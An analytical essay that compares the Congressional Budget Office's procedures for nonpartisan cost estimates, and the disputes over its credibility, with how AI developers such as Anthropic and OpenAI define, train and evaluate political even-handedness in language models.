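# What Nonpartisan Budget Scorekeepers Can Teach About Specifying Even-Handedness in AI Systems

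## What budget scorekeepers do, and what a neutrality rule for a language model is

A budget scorekeeper is a nonpartisan public body that estimates how proposed laws would change government spending, revenue and the deficit. It tries to give the same estimate to legislators who disagree with each other. The best known is the Congressional Budget Office (CBO), which serves the US Congress. Companies that build large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, face a similar problem because people on opposing political sides use the same model, and each side wants assurance that the other is not getting better service. Developers call the goal even-handedness, meaning that a model treats opposing political positions with the same depth, care and standards of evidence. Scorekeepers have spent half a century turning a similar goal into office procedures, some of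 which may be specific enough for developers to borrow.

### The Congressional Budget Office

Congress set up CBO through the Congressional Budget Act of 1974 because it wanted an alternative to the executive branch's figures, above all those from the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the President's budget office. According to *An Introduction to the Congressional Budget Office* (2026), CBO employs about 270 people, mostly economists and public policy analysts with advanced degrees. The Speaker of the House and the President pro tempore of the Senate jointly appoint its director for a four-year term, and the Act requires them to choose without regard to political affiliation. Each year the staff answer thousands of requests for technical help and produce dozens of reports and hundreds of cost estimates (about a thousand, according to another passage in the same document). They make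 no policy recommendations, which CBO regards as value judgments outside its job.

CBO reserves the word "scorekeepers" for the House and Senate Budget Committees, which enforce the budget rules. Journalists and scholars commonly apply it to CBO too, and this wider sense is more useful for comparing institutions. Several other bodies do related work. The Government Accountability Office (GAO) audits federal programmes for Congress and recommends changes to them. California's Legislative Analyst's Office advises the state legislature on its budget. Britain's Office for Budget Responsibility (OBR) produces the official economic and fiscal forecasts and judges whether the government is on course to meet its fiscal targets. The CPB, the Dutch government's economic policy bureau, calculates the effects of election programmes for parties that ask.

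### From a committee's request to a published score

Suppose a congressional committee is drafting a bill that pays states to insulate old houses and gives a tax credit to owners who do the work themselves. CBO usually sees such a bill before the public does, because committee staff ask it for a preliminary estimate, often of several versions. CBO's analysts reply by phone, by email or in a meeting, and the committee can then trim the grants or narrow the credit and ask again. These informal estimates do not go through full review, according to CBO's account of its processes. CBO keeps them confidential while the proposal is private, but once the text is public, anyone who asks can have the preliminary information.

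The formal stage begins when the full committee approves the bill. The law then requires CBO to produce a cost estimate for nearly every bill, with an exception for appropriation bills. This official estimate, called the score, gives the bill's expected effect on spending, revenue and the deficit, typically over the next 5 or 10 years.

The analysts measure a bill's effects against a baseline, CBO's projection of what happens without the bill. Suppose existing insulation grants would cost $10 billion over the decade, and the bill would bring the total to $14 billion. The score for that part of the bill is the difference, $4 billion of extra spending. With a different baseline, the same bill would have a different score. CBO generally assumes that current laws stay in place. Some of its rules for building the baseline come from the Balanced Budget and Emergency Deficit Control Act of 1985,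 and the agency developed others in consultation with the Budget Committees. CBO describes the baseline as a "neutral benchmark" against which members of Congress can measure a proposal. It does not offer the baseline as a prediction, since Congress often changes laws.

The analysts take the bill as written. They do not guess what its sponsors meant or how a later Congress might amend it. They account for people's reactions, such as how many states would apply for larger grants, but generally hold the size of the economy fixed. Budget specialists call the result a conventional estimate. CBO aims for a figure in the middle of the range of likely outcomes.

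The Joint Committee on Taxation (JCT) estimates the tax credit, and the law requires CBO to use JCT's figures for changes to the tax code. JCT has members from both chambers and its own professional staff, which works with CBO's staff where tax and spending provisions interact. For the 2022 climate and health legislation, JCT estimated the clean energy tax credits and CBO estimated the clean energy grants.

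Reviewers at several levels of the agency then check the estimate, partly for consistency with CBO's other projections. CBO sends it at the same time to the bill's sponsor, the senior members of both parties on the relevant committee, and the Budget Committees, and posts it on its website immediately afterwards. The law requires CBO to describe the basis of the estimate, so critics can dispute that as well as the total.

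CBO's estimates don't bind Congress. The Budget Committees can choose whether to rely on them when deciding if a bill breaks the budget rules. A member who thinks a bill breaks those rules can raise a point of order, a formal objection that can stop the bill or strip out a provision.

The score matters most under reconciliation, a procedure that lets budget bills pass the Senate with a simple majority, whereas most contested bills need 60 of 100 votes to end debate. In exchange, the bill must stay within dollar instructions that Congress has already given its committees in a budget resolution. The Byrd rule also lets senators object to provisions that have no budgetary effect, or that would add to deficits beyond the years the resolution covers. Whether a bill meets these limits depends largely on its score, and CBO now includes information about later decades in its estimates to help the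 committees rule on points of order. A party with a bare majority can therefore lose part of its programme over an estimate it dislikes, which gives both parties reason to care how the estimators set their rules.

### How a developer sets a model's political behaviour

A chatbot's answer reaches the reader without going through a Budget Committee, so the developer has to decide in advance how the model will handle a question about abortion or the minimum wage. That decision applies to millions of conversations that no employee will review.

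Developers usually start with written principles and then train the model towards them. One method is reinforcement learning, in which the developer rates the model's responses and adjusts the model to make the better-rated kinds more likely. Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) includes some of the target traits that the company has trained into Claude since early 2024. One is that the model tries to answer so that nobody could identify it as conservative or liberal.

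Developers can change a model's behavior more quickly through the system prompt, a set of instructions the model receives before the conversation starts, because they can rewrite it without retraining the model. Anthropic has also put its political guidelines there, and found that the prompt can make a substantial difference to Claude's responses, though it is not foolproof.

Evaluation shows the developer how far all this has worked. A grader, which may be a person or another model, judges the answers to a large set of political questions against written criteria. Anthropic relies on paired prompts, two versions of one request from opposing political sides. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, wrote about 500 questions on 100 topics, with five political slants for each topic. In OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) the company broke bias down into faults that a grader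 can look for:

- dismissing the user's viewpoint in political terms;
- amplifying the slant of the user's question;
- presenting political opinions as the model's own;
- covering one side where several legitimate views exist and the user did not ask for a one-sided account;
- declining a political question without a valid reason.

A neutrality rule, in the strict sense, is a written rule for a model's answers on contested politics that is precise enough that two people applying it reach the same verdict. A document of principles may or may not contain such rules. "Be fair to both sides" is too vague to qualify, because a progressive and a conservative can both endorse it and still disagree about every answer. "Do not state a preference between candidates unless the user asks for one" comes much closer.

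### What the developers' and governments' texts require

Anthropic's November 2025 list of ideal behaviours for Claude has six items. Claude should keep unsolicited political opinions to itself and lean towards balanced information. It should stay accurate and comprehensive on any topic, make the best case for most viewpoints on request, and represent several perspectives where empirical or moral consensus is lacking. It should prefer neutral terms to loaded ones. It should also engage respectfully, generally without unsolicited judgment or persuasion. Anthropic adopts a standard called the Ideological Turing Test for the best-case item. A description of a position passes if the people who hold that position would recognise and support it.

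The items vary in how much they leave to judgment. Two readers can usually agree on whether an answer contains an unsolicited opinion. They will agree less often on which of two names for a group of migrants is neutral, or on whether consensus is lacking. Qualifiers such as "most" and "where possible" leave more room for dispute. Anthropic concedes that there is no agreed definition of political bias. The list covers only Anthropic's own platforms. Businesses that use Claude through its programming interface can configure it to reflect their own values, within the company's usage policy.

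In January 2026 Anthropic published a new constitution for Claude, a long document explaining how the model should act and why. Nolan (2026) reported that the company was moving away from a simple list of principles because it believed models need to understand the reasons for the behaviour it wants. On politics, the constitution compares Claude to a judge, a mediator or a civil servant, who serve a divided public and by professional custom keep their own views to themselves. The comparison to a civil servant also fits a CBO analyst fairly well. Claude is meant to withhold its views mainly where informed people disagree because their values differ or the evidence is ambiguous. Anthropic wants it to state clear evidence plainly.

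Reasons may well guide a model better than rules in cases nobody foresaw, but they give an outsider less to check. The law professor Yuval Shany makes a related point in the University of Oxford's *Professor Yuval Shany discusses Claude's new constitution in latest article*. He says the constitution makes a real contribution to transparency and gives many concrete examples, but observes that much of it consists of broad principles rather than clear-cut rules.

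OpenAI has stayed closer to rules in its equivalent document, the Model Spec, whose newest version dates from 29 October 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* presents a text reorganised around five values, which Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) lists as faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, the blogger Mowshowitz (2026) found it similar to the previous version in philosophy and in practice. Mowshowitz still reads it as principles and rules of action, in contrast to Claude's constitution, which emphasises character.

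In February 2025, OpenAI introduced the political core of the Spec, a principle named "Seek the truth together", under which models should avoid steering users with an agenda. The principle remains a strong default. The Taiwanese journalist 林 (2026) reported in *OpenAI 更新 GPT 模型行為準則 聚焦五大核心價值提升 AI 倫理* that under the October text, a model should answer objectively unless a user or developer explicitly asks for a particular viewpoint, and should not adopt one by guessing at the user's preferences. According to the same report, OpenAI acknowledged that its models do not yet fully conform to the new text.

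The Spec ranks instructions in a chain of command. OpenAI's root-level rules come first, then the instructions of developers (the businesses that build products on the model), then those of users. Each principle in the Spec also has a level, which determines who can override it. According to Mowshowitz's *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, the rule "Assume an objective point of view" was at user level in the February 2025 version, which means that a user can override it by saying so. For example, a user can ask for a speech against a carbon tax. This is a directed request, one that asks the model to argue for or write from a stated position, and it overrides the Spec's default of objectivity.

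OpenAI sets a stricter objectivity rule for itself than for its customers. *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes the Spec as OpenAI's formal framework for model behaviour and points to a commitment never to use system messages to intentionally compromise objectivity in the company's own products, such as ChatGPT. The commitment does not cover other companies' products.

OpenAI revised the Spec five times in fourteen months. *Model Release Notes*, the company's dated public log, lists revisions in September, October and December 2025 and in August 2026, and the fifth was the October 2026 rewrite. The August 2026 revision clarified how models should handle false or unsupported premises, which is relevant to loaded questions, those with a disputed or false premise, or a hostile description, built into them. Most of CBO's processes, by contrast, have been in place since the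 1970s. Frequent revision is understandable in a young technology, but it makes it harder for outsiders to learn the rules and hold the company to them.

In July 2025 President Trump signed an executive order, "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government", that lets federal agencies buy only language models that meet two principles, truth-seeking and ideological neutrality. Developers may not intentionally build partisan or ideological judgments into a model's outputs unless the user prompts for them or can readily see them. The order's example of ideological dogma is diversity, equity and inclusion, a cause that belongs to one side of American politics.

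OMB, the office Congress had wanted an alternative to in 1974, turned the order into purchasing guidance in December 2025 with memorandum M-26-04. The memorandum requires models to be "neutral, nonpartisan tools", truthful when a user seeks facts or analysis, and open about uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory. Vendors must supply documentation and a channel for complaints. Hickok (2026), in *White House Takes Aim at Biased AI in Government, Leaves Key Gaps*, approves of the aims but finds the enforcement weak, because vendors may evaluate themselves, complaints usually go to the vendor rather than the government, and agencies need to amend existing contracts only "to the extent practicable".

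Hickok's organisation had joined a coalition that warned OMB that xAI's model Grok was neither objective nor neutral and so breached the executive order. The administration kept expanding Grok's use anyway. Hickok is a party to this dispute, but it shows that because OMB prescribed no common test of neutrality, a complainant and an agency can read the same sentence and reach opposite conclusions.

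*A Practical Definition of Political Neutrality for AI*, from the Center for Human-Compatible AI, also proposes a definition based on how people receive an answer, called "maximum equal approval". Surveyors ask people on each side of an issue whether an answer fairly represents their view, and the neutral answer is the one with the highest approval that all sides can reach simultaneously. This approach is attractive because partisans themselves judge the answers, but surveys are expensive, and a developer cannot run one for every question users type.

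### Four questions for every procedure

A scorekeeper's procedure is worth copying into a model's rules only if it passes four tests. One is whether someone can write it before the case arises. If a rule appears after the bill, or after the awkward prompt, people may suspect that its drafter looked at the result first. The 1985 baseline rules do well on this test because they predate every bill that CBO now scores. Maximum equal approval does less well because, although its formula is fixed, nobody knows what answer it requires on a given question until the survey results come in.

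One test of a procedure is whether it gives the same treatment when the parties are swapped. The method should stay the same, including the depth of the answer and the standard of evidence, but the conclusion may differ. Scorekeepers use one method for a tax rise and a tax cut, and the scores have opposite signs. Similarly, an accurate comparison of two politicians' records may favour one of them. An instruction against dogma that names only one side's dogma is less likely to pass this test.

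Outsiders also need to be able to tell from the answer itself whether a chatbot followed the rule. A CBO estimate includes its basis, but people reading a chatbot's answer can't see how the chatbot was trained and often can't see its system prompt. If the rule were to state the main objection to a proposal, they could check compliance by reading one answer. To detect a breach of OpenAI's ban on guessing at a user's politics, they would have to compare many answers to users with different histories.

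The remaining question is whether the public knows who can change the procedure. Congress can amend the statutes behind CBO's baseline, and the agency develops other rules with committees whose members are publicly known. OpenAI writes the Model Spec and keeps a public log of its revisions. However, a business that builds on the model can ask for a political viewpoint in the system prompt. Its customers never see that prompt, so they can't know that the published default no longer applies to them.

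## Whether both parties trust the scorekeepers, and what that trust rests on

Developers have reason to copy CBO's procedures only if both parties trust the agency and the procedures helped earn that trust. Both conditions are disputable. During the debate over the 2025 tax bill, President Trump and his allies accused CBO's staff of being partisan and getting the numbers wrong. Even if both parties do trust CBO, that trust may come more from accurate forecasts or powerful supporters in Congress than from any procedure a developer could copy.

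### The forecasting record

After a fiscal year ends, CBO checks its projections against what the government raised and spent. *The Accuracy of CBO's Budget Projections for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026) covers the agency's June 2024 projections, adjusted for laws that Congress passed afterwards.

| | Actual amount, 2025 | Error in CBO's projection | Average size of past errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $5.2 trillion | 6% too low | 6% |
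| Spending | $7.0 trillion | 2% too low | 3% |
| Deficit | $1.8 trillion | too high by 0.7% of GDP | 1.1% of GDP |

The averages go back to 1983 for revenue and spending and to 1985 for the deficit. By that standard, 2025 was an ordinary year for revenue and a fairly good one for spending and the deficit.

Tariffs explain a good part of the revenue error. CBO projected $76 billion in customs duties, and the government collected $195 billion because Trump raised tariffs after taking office. Under a long-standing agreement with the Budget Committees, CBO leaves changes in administrative policy out of its baseline until the administration has taken clear, official and public action. The deficit error shrinks to 0.3% of GDP when customs duties are excluded. To get closer, CBO's analysts would have had to guess in June 2024 who would win the election and what the winner would do about tariffs,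 and defend that guess to both parties.

CBO also compares its economic forecasts with the administration's and with the Blue Chip consensus, an average of about 50 private forecasts. *CBO's Economic Forecasting Record* (2023) covers two-year and five-year forecasts, and the 2025 update adds the Survey of Professional Forecasters. In the 2023 edition, CBO found that its forecasts tended to be more accurate than the administration's and about as accurate as Blue Chip's. All the forecasters missed turning points in the business cycle.

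Unlike CBO, the administration has policies to promote when it makes forecasts. In September 2025, CBO expected growth to settle at about 1.8% a year, while the administration's budget office, OMB, projected about 3%. CBO's figures were close to those of the Federal Reserve and most outside modellers, according to the Committee for a Responsible Federal Budget's *CBO Releases Economic Projections From 2025 to 2028*.

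A good forecasting record doesn't prove that CBO's scores are accurate, since a score isolates the effect of one bill. Philip Joyce, a public policy professor who once worked at CBO, explained to Congress in *The Role of the Congressional Budget Office in a Modern Congress* (2021) why the agency seldom checks its scores. Most of the bills never become law, and most of the rest alter existing programmes, where nobody can later separate the money the bill added from what the programme would have spent anyway.

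Medicare's prescription drug benefit, which Congress created in 2003, is an exception because it was new. CBO expected it to cost $550 billion over ten years and later found that figure about $200 billion too high, as Joyce recounted at a Brookings event (transcript in *The Congressional Budget Office at 40*, 2015). In March 2010, CBO also expected about 21 million people to have insurance through the Affordable Care Act's new marketplaces in 2016, but only about half as many did.

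### Whether the errors favour one party

Critics on the right say CBO's errors are biased against their policies. An opinion article in RealClearMarkets (2026) argues that CBO repeatedly underestimates revenue, which encourages tax increases and discourages tax cuts, and cites the 6% average error as evidence. That average can't show bias because it ignores whether the estimates were too high or too low. A forecaster who was 6% too high one year and 6% too low the next would have the same average. The article also cites a 25% underestimate of corporate tax receipts in 2022, which is an error in the direction it alleges but covers only one tax in one year.

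OpenTheBooks, a group critical of CBO, accepts that the agency's routine forecasts have been generally accurate but objects to its estimates for major legislation. It points to charges that CBO underestimates the cost of Democratic programmes and overestimates the economic losses from Republican tax cuts.

The large misses don't all point that way. In 2001 CBO projected $5.6 trillion in surpluses over ten years. The surpluses never appeared, but the projection helped clear the way for George W. Bush's tax cuts. The error on the drug benefit made a programme that Bush signed look more expensive than it was. It is hard to say which party the marketplace error favoured. CBO overstated how many people the marketplaces would serve under a Democratic law, and so it also overstated the cost of the subsidies.

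Joyce told Congress in 2021 that there was "little evidence" that CBO systematically underestimates costs. This lack of evidence is weaker than evidence of balance. To test for balance properly, researchers would need to take many enacted bills, record whether each score was too high or too low, and sort the results by the sponsor's party. The problems that keep CBO from checking its scores would hamper this test too.

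### Reliance and trust

Members of both parties use CBO's numbers, but they have little choice. Bill Gradison, a former Republican congressman, said at the Brookings event that he had to work with the official score whether or not he thought it was right. He also told a story that comes closer to showing trust. Del Latta, the senior Republican on the House Budget Committee, told him privately that "maybe this place is on the level" after CBO published something that infuriated Jim Wright, the Democratic Speaker of the House.

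Investors are free to ignore CBO, but it has a good reputation among them. Alec Phillips, an economist at the bank Goldman Sachs, told the same audience that his team had come to see little reason to make its own deficit forecasts, because the bank kept getting them wrong while CBO got them right.

These are insiders' recollections at an anniversary event, and they don't show whether a score changes a partisan's mind. An experiment could test that by showing Democrats and Republicans the same bill, giving CBO's estimate to half of each group, and checking whether the informed halves moved closer together. Gradison's story supports a more modest claim, that a party warms to CBO when it sees the other side get hurt.

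### How CBO built its reputation

Few people expected a nonpartisan office to last in Congress. Alice Rivlin, CBO's first director, recalled in a Brookings piece for the office's 40th anniversary that sceptics would not have bet on it lasting 40 months, and that reporters were particularly doubtful.

*The Congressional Budget Office at Middle Age*, Joyce's paper for Brookings, explains how CBO survived. Rivlin, its first director, hired people for technical skill and decided that CBO would make no policy recommendations. In her *Testimony on oversight of the Congressional Budget Office* (2018), she called this decision her most important contribution to CBO's credibility. CBO then criticised presidents' optimistic figures, even when the president belonged to the director's party. Rivlin, a Democrat, challenged Jimmy Carter's energy policy in 1977 and Ronald Reagan's economic projections in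 1981.

The Budget Committees also protected the agency, because a credible CBO helped them stand up to the White House. Joyce told the Brookings audience that the Reagan administration wanted to get rid of Rivlin, and that Pete Domenici, a Republican senator, stepped in to stop it.

The best-known ruling against a director's own side came in 1994, when CBO assessed President Clinton's health plan under Robert Reischauer, whom a Democratic Congress had appointed. The plan required employers and individuals to pay premiums to regional bodies called health alliances, and the White House wanted to keep this money outside the federal budget. CBO concluded that the premiums were government receipts because the law would compel people to pay them. It also estimated that the plan would add $74 billion to deficits over six years, whereas the White House had promised a reduction of about $59 billion.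 Joyce says that people still blame or credit CBO for helping to defeat the plan.

Any agency can say it is neutral. Reischauer's ruling was better evidence of neutrality because it hurt the people who had given him the job. But it is also evidence about Reischauer personally, and Joyce treats CBO's history as largely a story of leadership. The ban on recommendations is the only cause in Joyce's account that is a rule an AI developer could copy. The others are a series of stubborn directors and a group of legislators who found it useful to defend them.

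### The formal safeguards

CBO has written protections, though some are weaker than they look. Two congressional officers appoint the director, but when one party controls both chambers, both officers belong to it and the other party has no veto. The law also requires CBO to hire staff without regard to political affiliation. Rudolph Penner reinforced that rule when he became director in 1983. Some people advised him to fire the existing staff, as a new member of Congress might, but he refused in order to protect the agency's nonpartisan image, according to Government Executive's *How the Congressional Budget Office Won Over Lawmakers* (2015).

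CBO's statement of its safeguards also lists strict rules against financial conflicts of interest and limits on employees' political activities. Outside specialists add to the internal review by checking analytic reports when practical, and two panels advise CBO, one on economics and one on health, but CBO makes the final judgment. It chooses panel members to represent a range of views and asks them to disclose political activity and financial interests that might influence them or appear to.

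The limits on political activity reduce an analyst's motive to slant an estimate and make the analyst harder to accuse of bias. Reviewers can catch a slanted estimate, but only if some of them hold different views from the analyst.

### The attacks on CBO

In 2025 the Foundation for Government Accountability, a right-of-centre think tank, tried to show that CBO's staff are politically alike. It matched 84% of employees to voter registration records. Of those, 78.9% were registered Democrats and 12.5% Republicans, the Daily Caller News Foundation reported. In the health division, more than 93% were Democrats. The American Accountability Foundation, another conservative group, counted donations and primary votes as well as registration, and found Democratic ties for 26 of the division's 32 employees, according to Fox News.

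In The Daily Signal's *How a 'Nonpartisan' Government Budget Office May Be Misleading Lawmakers on Spending*, CBO answers the charge of bias by saying that it hires for expertise and without regard to party. Joyce responded more sharply in an article that Econbrowser (2025) excerpted, calling the charge an insult to the staff and pointing to the formal and informal checks on their work.

Party registration is a loose guide to belief, especially in Washington, a city so Democratic that people who want a say in local government have reason to vote in the Democratic primary. It is an even weaker guide to whether a given estimate is wrong. But these points don't answer the complaint of groupthink made by the head of the American Accountability Foundation, because groupthink requires no bad faith. Analysts with similar politics may read ambiguous evidence the same way, and colleagues who share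 those politics may not notice. CBO can't correct this through hiring, because it is barred from considering party, so it has to rely on outside review.

The attacks intensified in June 2025, when CBO estimated that the House version of the Republican tax and spending bill would add $2.4 trillion to deficits over ten years and leave 10.9 million more people without health insurance. Republicans replied that the figures came from a misguided view of the economy, as Caldwell (2025) reported in *House Republicans Dispute CBO's Deficit Scoring of 'Big, Beautiful Bill'*. They also disputed the baseline, and some claimed that CBO had underestimated revenue after Trump's 2017 tax cuts. Joyce attributed that gap entirely to unforeseen pandemic-era inflation. That may overstate inflation's role, since the error has many possible causes, but rising prices do increase tax receipts.

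Keith Hall, who directed CBO from 2015 to 2019, defended it in *Barron's*. A Republican Congress had appointed Hall, so he was not protecting his party, though a former director has a stake in the agency's reputation. CBO itself responded mostly with explanations. According to *Transparency at CBO* (2026), CBO's director, Phillip Swagel, met with more than a hundred members of Congress in 2025, and much of the discussion concerned this bill. In February 2026, the agency published a paper on how it had estimated the new law's effects on the economy.

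Joyce worried most that criticism now came from inside Congress and that the Budget Committees were no longer defending CBO. The House committee held an oversight hearing in November 2025. All eight members whose follow-up questions appear in CBO's *Answers to Questions for the Record Following a Hearing* are Republicans. Oversight is the committee's job, and hard questions are not an attack. But if Joyce is right that the committees' protection helped make CBO credible, the agency is losing a source of credibility that better documentation can't replace.

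Complaints from the left tend to be about what a score omits. The score of a public health programme shows what it costs the Treasury but not the lives it may save. It may even count longer lives as an expense, because people who live longer draw government-funded care for longer. Joyce concedes that a score can be a "radically incomplete picture" of a bill. He argues that benefits are much harder to price than costs, and that weighing one against the other would bring CBO close to making recommendations. CBO publishes some of the missing material separately, and its plans for 2026 include papers on how research spending affects the economy and how changes to Medicaid affect household incomes. Findings like these usually stay outside the official total, so legislators can easily ignore them.

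Joyce admits that budget offices have one bias, toward demanding more proof than a policy's advocates would like. This frustrates Democrats who promise savings from better health care and Republicans who promise growth from lower taxes. If CBO holds both to the same standard of proof, it treats them equally, even though neither will feel well treated.

### The fight over the Government Accountability Office

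GAO, Congress's auditor, is a current test of how far good procedure protects a body whose leadership is in dispute. On 16 November 2026 Trump nominated Eric Ueland, a deputy director of OMB, to lead GAO for a 15-year term. GAO had repeatedly found that the administration broke the law by withholding money Congress had approved. Russell Vought, Ueland's superior at OMB, had called the agency "hyper partisan", as Krawzak (2026) reported in *White House budget aide Ueland slated to head GAO*. The head of GAO can also sue the executive branch over withheld funds. A 2025 Supreme Court ruling suggested that perhaps nobody else can, according to Rosenberg (2026), in *Trump Nominates a Loyalist to Key Watchdog Role*.

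As a safeguard for this appointment, the law provides for a ten-member congressional commission, which is supposed to send the President at least three names. Gary Peters, the senior Democrat on the Senate committee that handled the nomination, said that the commission never met. Rand Paul, the Republican chairman, defended the process and said that both parties agree GAO is objective, but added that waste and fraud had worsened because Congress ignored GAO's recommendations. Ueland promised the committee that he would not be "a stooge". On 1 December the committee approved his nomination 8 to 7, along party lines (Bracken, 2026, *Senate panel advances Eric Ueland's nomination to lead GAO in party-line vote*).

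The full Senate has not voted yet. Thom Tillis, a retiring Republican, is keeping Ueland out of the group of nominees whom the Senate will confirm together (Heckman, 2026, *Trump's GAO pick advanced by committee*). John Curtis, another Republican who had doubts, has since accepted Ueland's assurances of independence (Talking Points Memo, 2026, *Curtis Is Convinced Vought's Top Deputy Will Uphold GAO's 'Independence'*). Republicans have little time, since Democrats take control of Congress in January.

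GAO's auditors would have the same manuals under Ueland, but 540 former employees argued in a letter to the committee that this would not be enough. If one party considers the leadership partisan, they wrote, "even the strongest evidence becomes easy to dismiss." Vought's remark suggests that GAO had already lost the other party's confidence, or at least the White House's. The appointment rule offered little protection once the majority chose to bypass it.

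Trump could not do the same at CBO, because the President has no part in choosing its director. But the leaders of a party that controlled both chambers could choose a loyalist, and the legal requirement to ignore party affiliation would be hard to enforce.

### Who checks the people who write a model's rules

The same AI company writes the neutrality rules, trains the model to follow them, designs the test and publishes the grade. CBO also reports on its own accuracy, but it compares its projections with the Treasury's figures, which it does not control. A developer grading its model's answers on abortion has nothing equivalent to compare them with.

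Neither party has a say in who writes OpenAI's Model Spec or Claude's constitution. The developers also lobby on laws that would regulate them, so when a user asks a chatbot about an AI bill, its developer is in a position more like OMB's than CBO's. Critics could examine an AI company's staff as the FGA examined CBO's. If they found a similar imbalance, saying that the company hires on merit would satisfy them no more than it did in CBO's case.

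Automated grading has a problem similar to groupthink. If a developer uses one of its own models to judge whether another's wording is neutral, both have probably learned similar ideas of neutrality from similar training, so the grader may approve phrases that an opponent would object to. Running the grader several times would make the score steadier but wouldn't remove the shared assumption. A grader from another company helps somewhat, although models trained on much the same text may miss the same problems.

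Developers could copy CBO's advisory panels fairly easily. They could recruit reviewers from across the political range, require them to disclose their political and financial ties, and publish their objections to a draft rule beside the company's replies. Developers could also improve on the joint appointment of CBO's director by having people from opposing sides each write half of the test questions and agree on the grading criteria before seeing any answers. Each side could have a veto, which the minority party in Congress lacks over the choice of director.

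Outside evaluators are most useful when they choose questions the company hasn't seen, test the version customers use, and publish without needing its permission. If they repeat the work for several years, the public can check their track record, as it can with CBO's forecasts. The fight over GAO is a reason to ask who appoints the evaluators and who can dismiss them. A company that pays an evaluator and controls its access to the model can end the arrangement after a bad result.

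Evaluators can establish whether a model follows a rule but not whether the rule is fair, so a developer could pass every test while following a slanted rule. Deciding whether a rule is fair requires judges whom both sides accept, and AI companies lack the incentive that helped Congress find them. Each party tolerated CBO partly because it expected to need the agency when the other held the White House, whereas a party that dislikes one chatbot can recommend another.

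A developer can still give both sides the kind of evidence that Reischauer's ruling gave them. Before anyone knows the result of an outside evaluation, the developer can commit to publishing it, and then do so even when the result embarrasses the company.

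## Deciding where to stop: giving effects without recommending

Alice Rivlin took credit for CBO's ban on policy recommendations, but Congress also called for it. The 1974 Act described the office's duties in fairly general terms. In December 1975, Congress attached instructions to CBO's first appropriation telling it to take no position on any policy issue. According to a profile the Congressional Budget Office (1990) wrote of itself, the legislators who negotiated the text explained that debate over public policy "must be conducted by elected officials".

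On 5 January 1976, Rivlin sent her executive staff a memo saying that the Congressional Budget Office (CBO) had to be objective and nonpartisan, and had to be seen that way. Its publications had to be balanced, thorough and "free of any partisan tinge", she wrote, and its task was to give the whole Congress information for its decisions. That May she told Congress that CBO would take no side on spending and tax proposals, but would give its best estimate of what they would cost or raise and how they would affect the economy. Both texts appear in CBO's *Alice M. Rivlin, CBO's Founding Director*.

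CBO says today that it makes no recommendations because policy choices involve value judgments that the agency "does not and should not make". An analyst can estimate how much a tax would cut pollution and how much it would add to household bills, but these estimates can't settle how much cleaner air is worth in higher bills. Congress gave a different reason in 1975, which was about authority. Even an analyst with excellent values has no mandate from voters. In its 1990 profile, CBO added that taking a position on one issue could bring charges of bias and make the agency less useful to Congress.

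All three reasons apply to a chatbot's developer. The one about authority may be the strongest, because voters didn't elect the developer and can't remove it.

The ban on recommendations has exceptions. CBO has recommended that Congress budget for several years at a time and that it record federal loans by the subsidy they contain rather than by their cash flows. The agency acknowledged in 1990 that such matters are sometimes quite controversial, but said people usually regard its advice on them as politically neutral. It does not judge some other technical matters, such as whether a bill is open to a point of order, according to the Congressional Budget Office's *CBO's Mission*.

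### One carbon tax in four editions

CBO publishes volumes of options for reducing the deficit instead of making recommendations. It produced the first in 1980 for the House Budget Committee, and the volume was so popular that CBO made it part of its annual report two years later. The options come from bills, presidents' budgets, congressional offices, federal agencies and the private sector. The 2018 edition, *Options for Reducing the Deficit*, had 121. CBO tells readers that it neither endorses nor opposes an option by including it.

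One of the 121 options was a tax of $25 per metric ton on most US greenhouse gas emissions, rising by 2% a year on top of inflation. The Congressional Budget Office's entry on it, *Impose a Tax on Emissions of Greenhouse Gases*, begins with background, stating as fact that greenhouse gases contribute to climate change and that climate change imposes costs on countries around the world. It also mentions some benefits of warming, such as fewer deaths from cold.

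CBO then estimates that the tax would raise $1,099 billion from 2019 to 2028, and that by 2028 the taxed emissions would be 11% lower than under current law. It says these figures are uncertain because nobody knows how much the country would emit without the tax or how strongly businesses and households would react to higher prices.

CBO then turns to the arguments. One in favour of the tax is that it would cut emissions more cheaply than regulation, because everyone would face the same price and make only the cuts that cost less than $25 a ton. Another is that greenhouse gases affect the climate for decades, so delay makes it harder to avoid later damage, which could be catastrophic.

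One argument against the tax is that it would make many goods more expensive to produce, while most of the direct benefits over the next several decades might go to people outside the United States. Some industries could move to countries without such a tax. The tax would also have little effect on the climate unless other large emitters made substantial cuts of their own.

CBO then describes an alternative, in which the government caps total emissions and auctions permits, and the entry ends there. A legislator who cares a great deal about harm to people in poor countries and one who counts only the interests of Americans could both rely on this entry and vote in opposite ways.

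Some readers mistake a listed option for a recommendation. The Daily Caller News Foundation reported that CBO had "suggested" a $1 trillion carbon tax. FOX Business headlined its report on the December 2024 edition *The federal deficit keeps growing and the Congressional Budget Office has solutions*. If journalists can misread a document with a disclaimer in its introduction, a developer should expect people to misread a chatbot's answer, especially when they see only a screenshot of part of it.

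In the 2022 version of the entry, the Congressional Budget Office (CBO) replaced the arguments for and against the tax with sections on particular effects, such as the effects on the budget, on rich and poor households, and on the economy. In 2018, CBO had presented the tax's low cost per ton as "an argument in favor", but in 2022 it simply stated that the tax would cut emissions where doing so was cheapest. It did the same with the movement of production abroad, which had been an argument against the tax. The new format is better in this respect because economists can study both claims, and readers may mistake a finding for opinion when it is introduced as one side's argument.

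The Congressional Budget Office's (CBO's) latest edition, *Options for Reducing the Deficit* (2024), has 76 options and much shorter entries. It gives estimates for four versions of the carbon tax, ranging from $645 billion to $919 billion over ten years, and refers readers to the 2022 discussion for the rest. Other organisations can supply the arguments. The Concord Coalition, which campaigns for lower deficits, publishes a budget exercise that combines descriptions and estimates, most of them from CBO, with arguments labelled "Proponent" and "Opponent".

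### Bodies with other mandates

Some nonpartisan bodies, including GAO, make recommendations. California's Legislative Analyst, whose work is closer to CBO's, was routinely taking policy positions in 1990, when CBO compared the two offices. It still advises legislators on which of the governor's proposals to accept. GAO and the Legislative Analyst have both long had a reputation for being nonpartisan.

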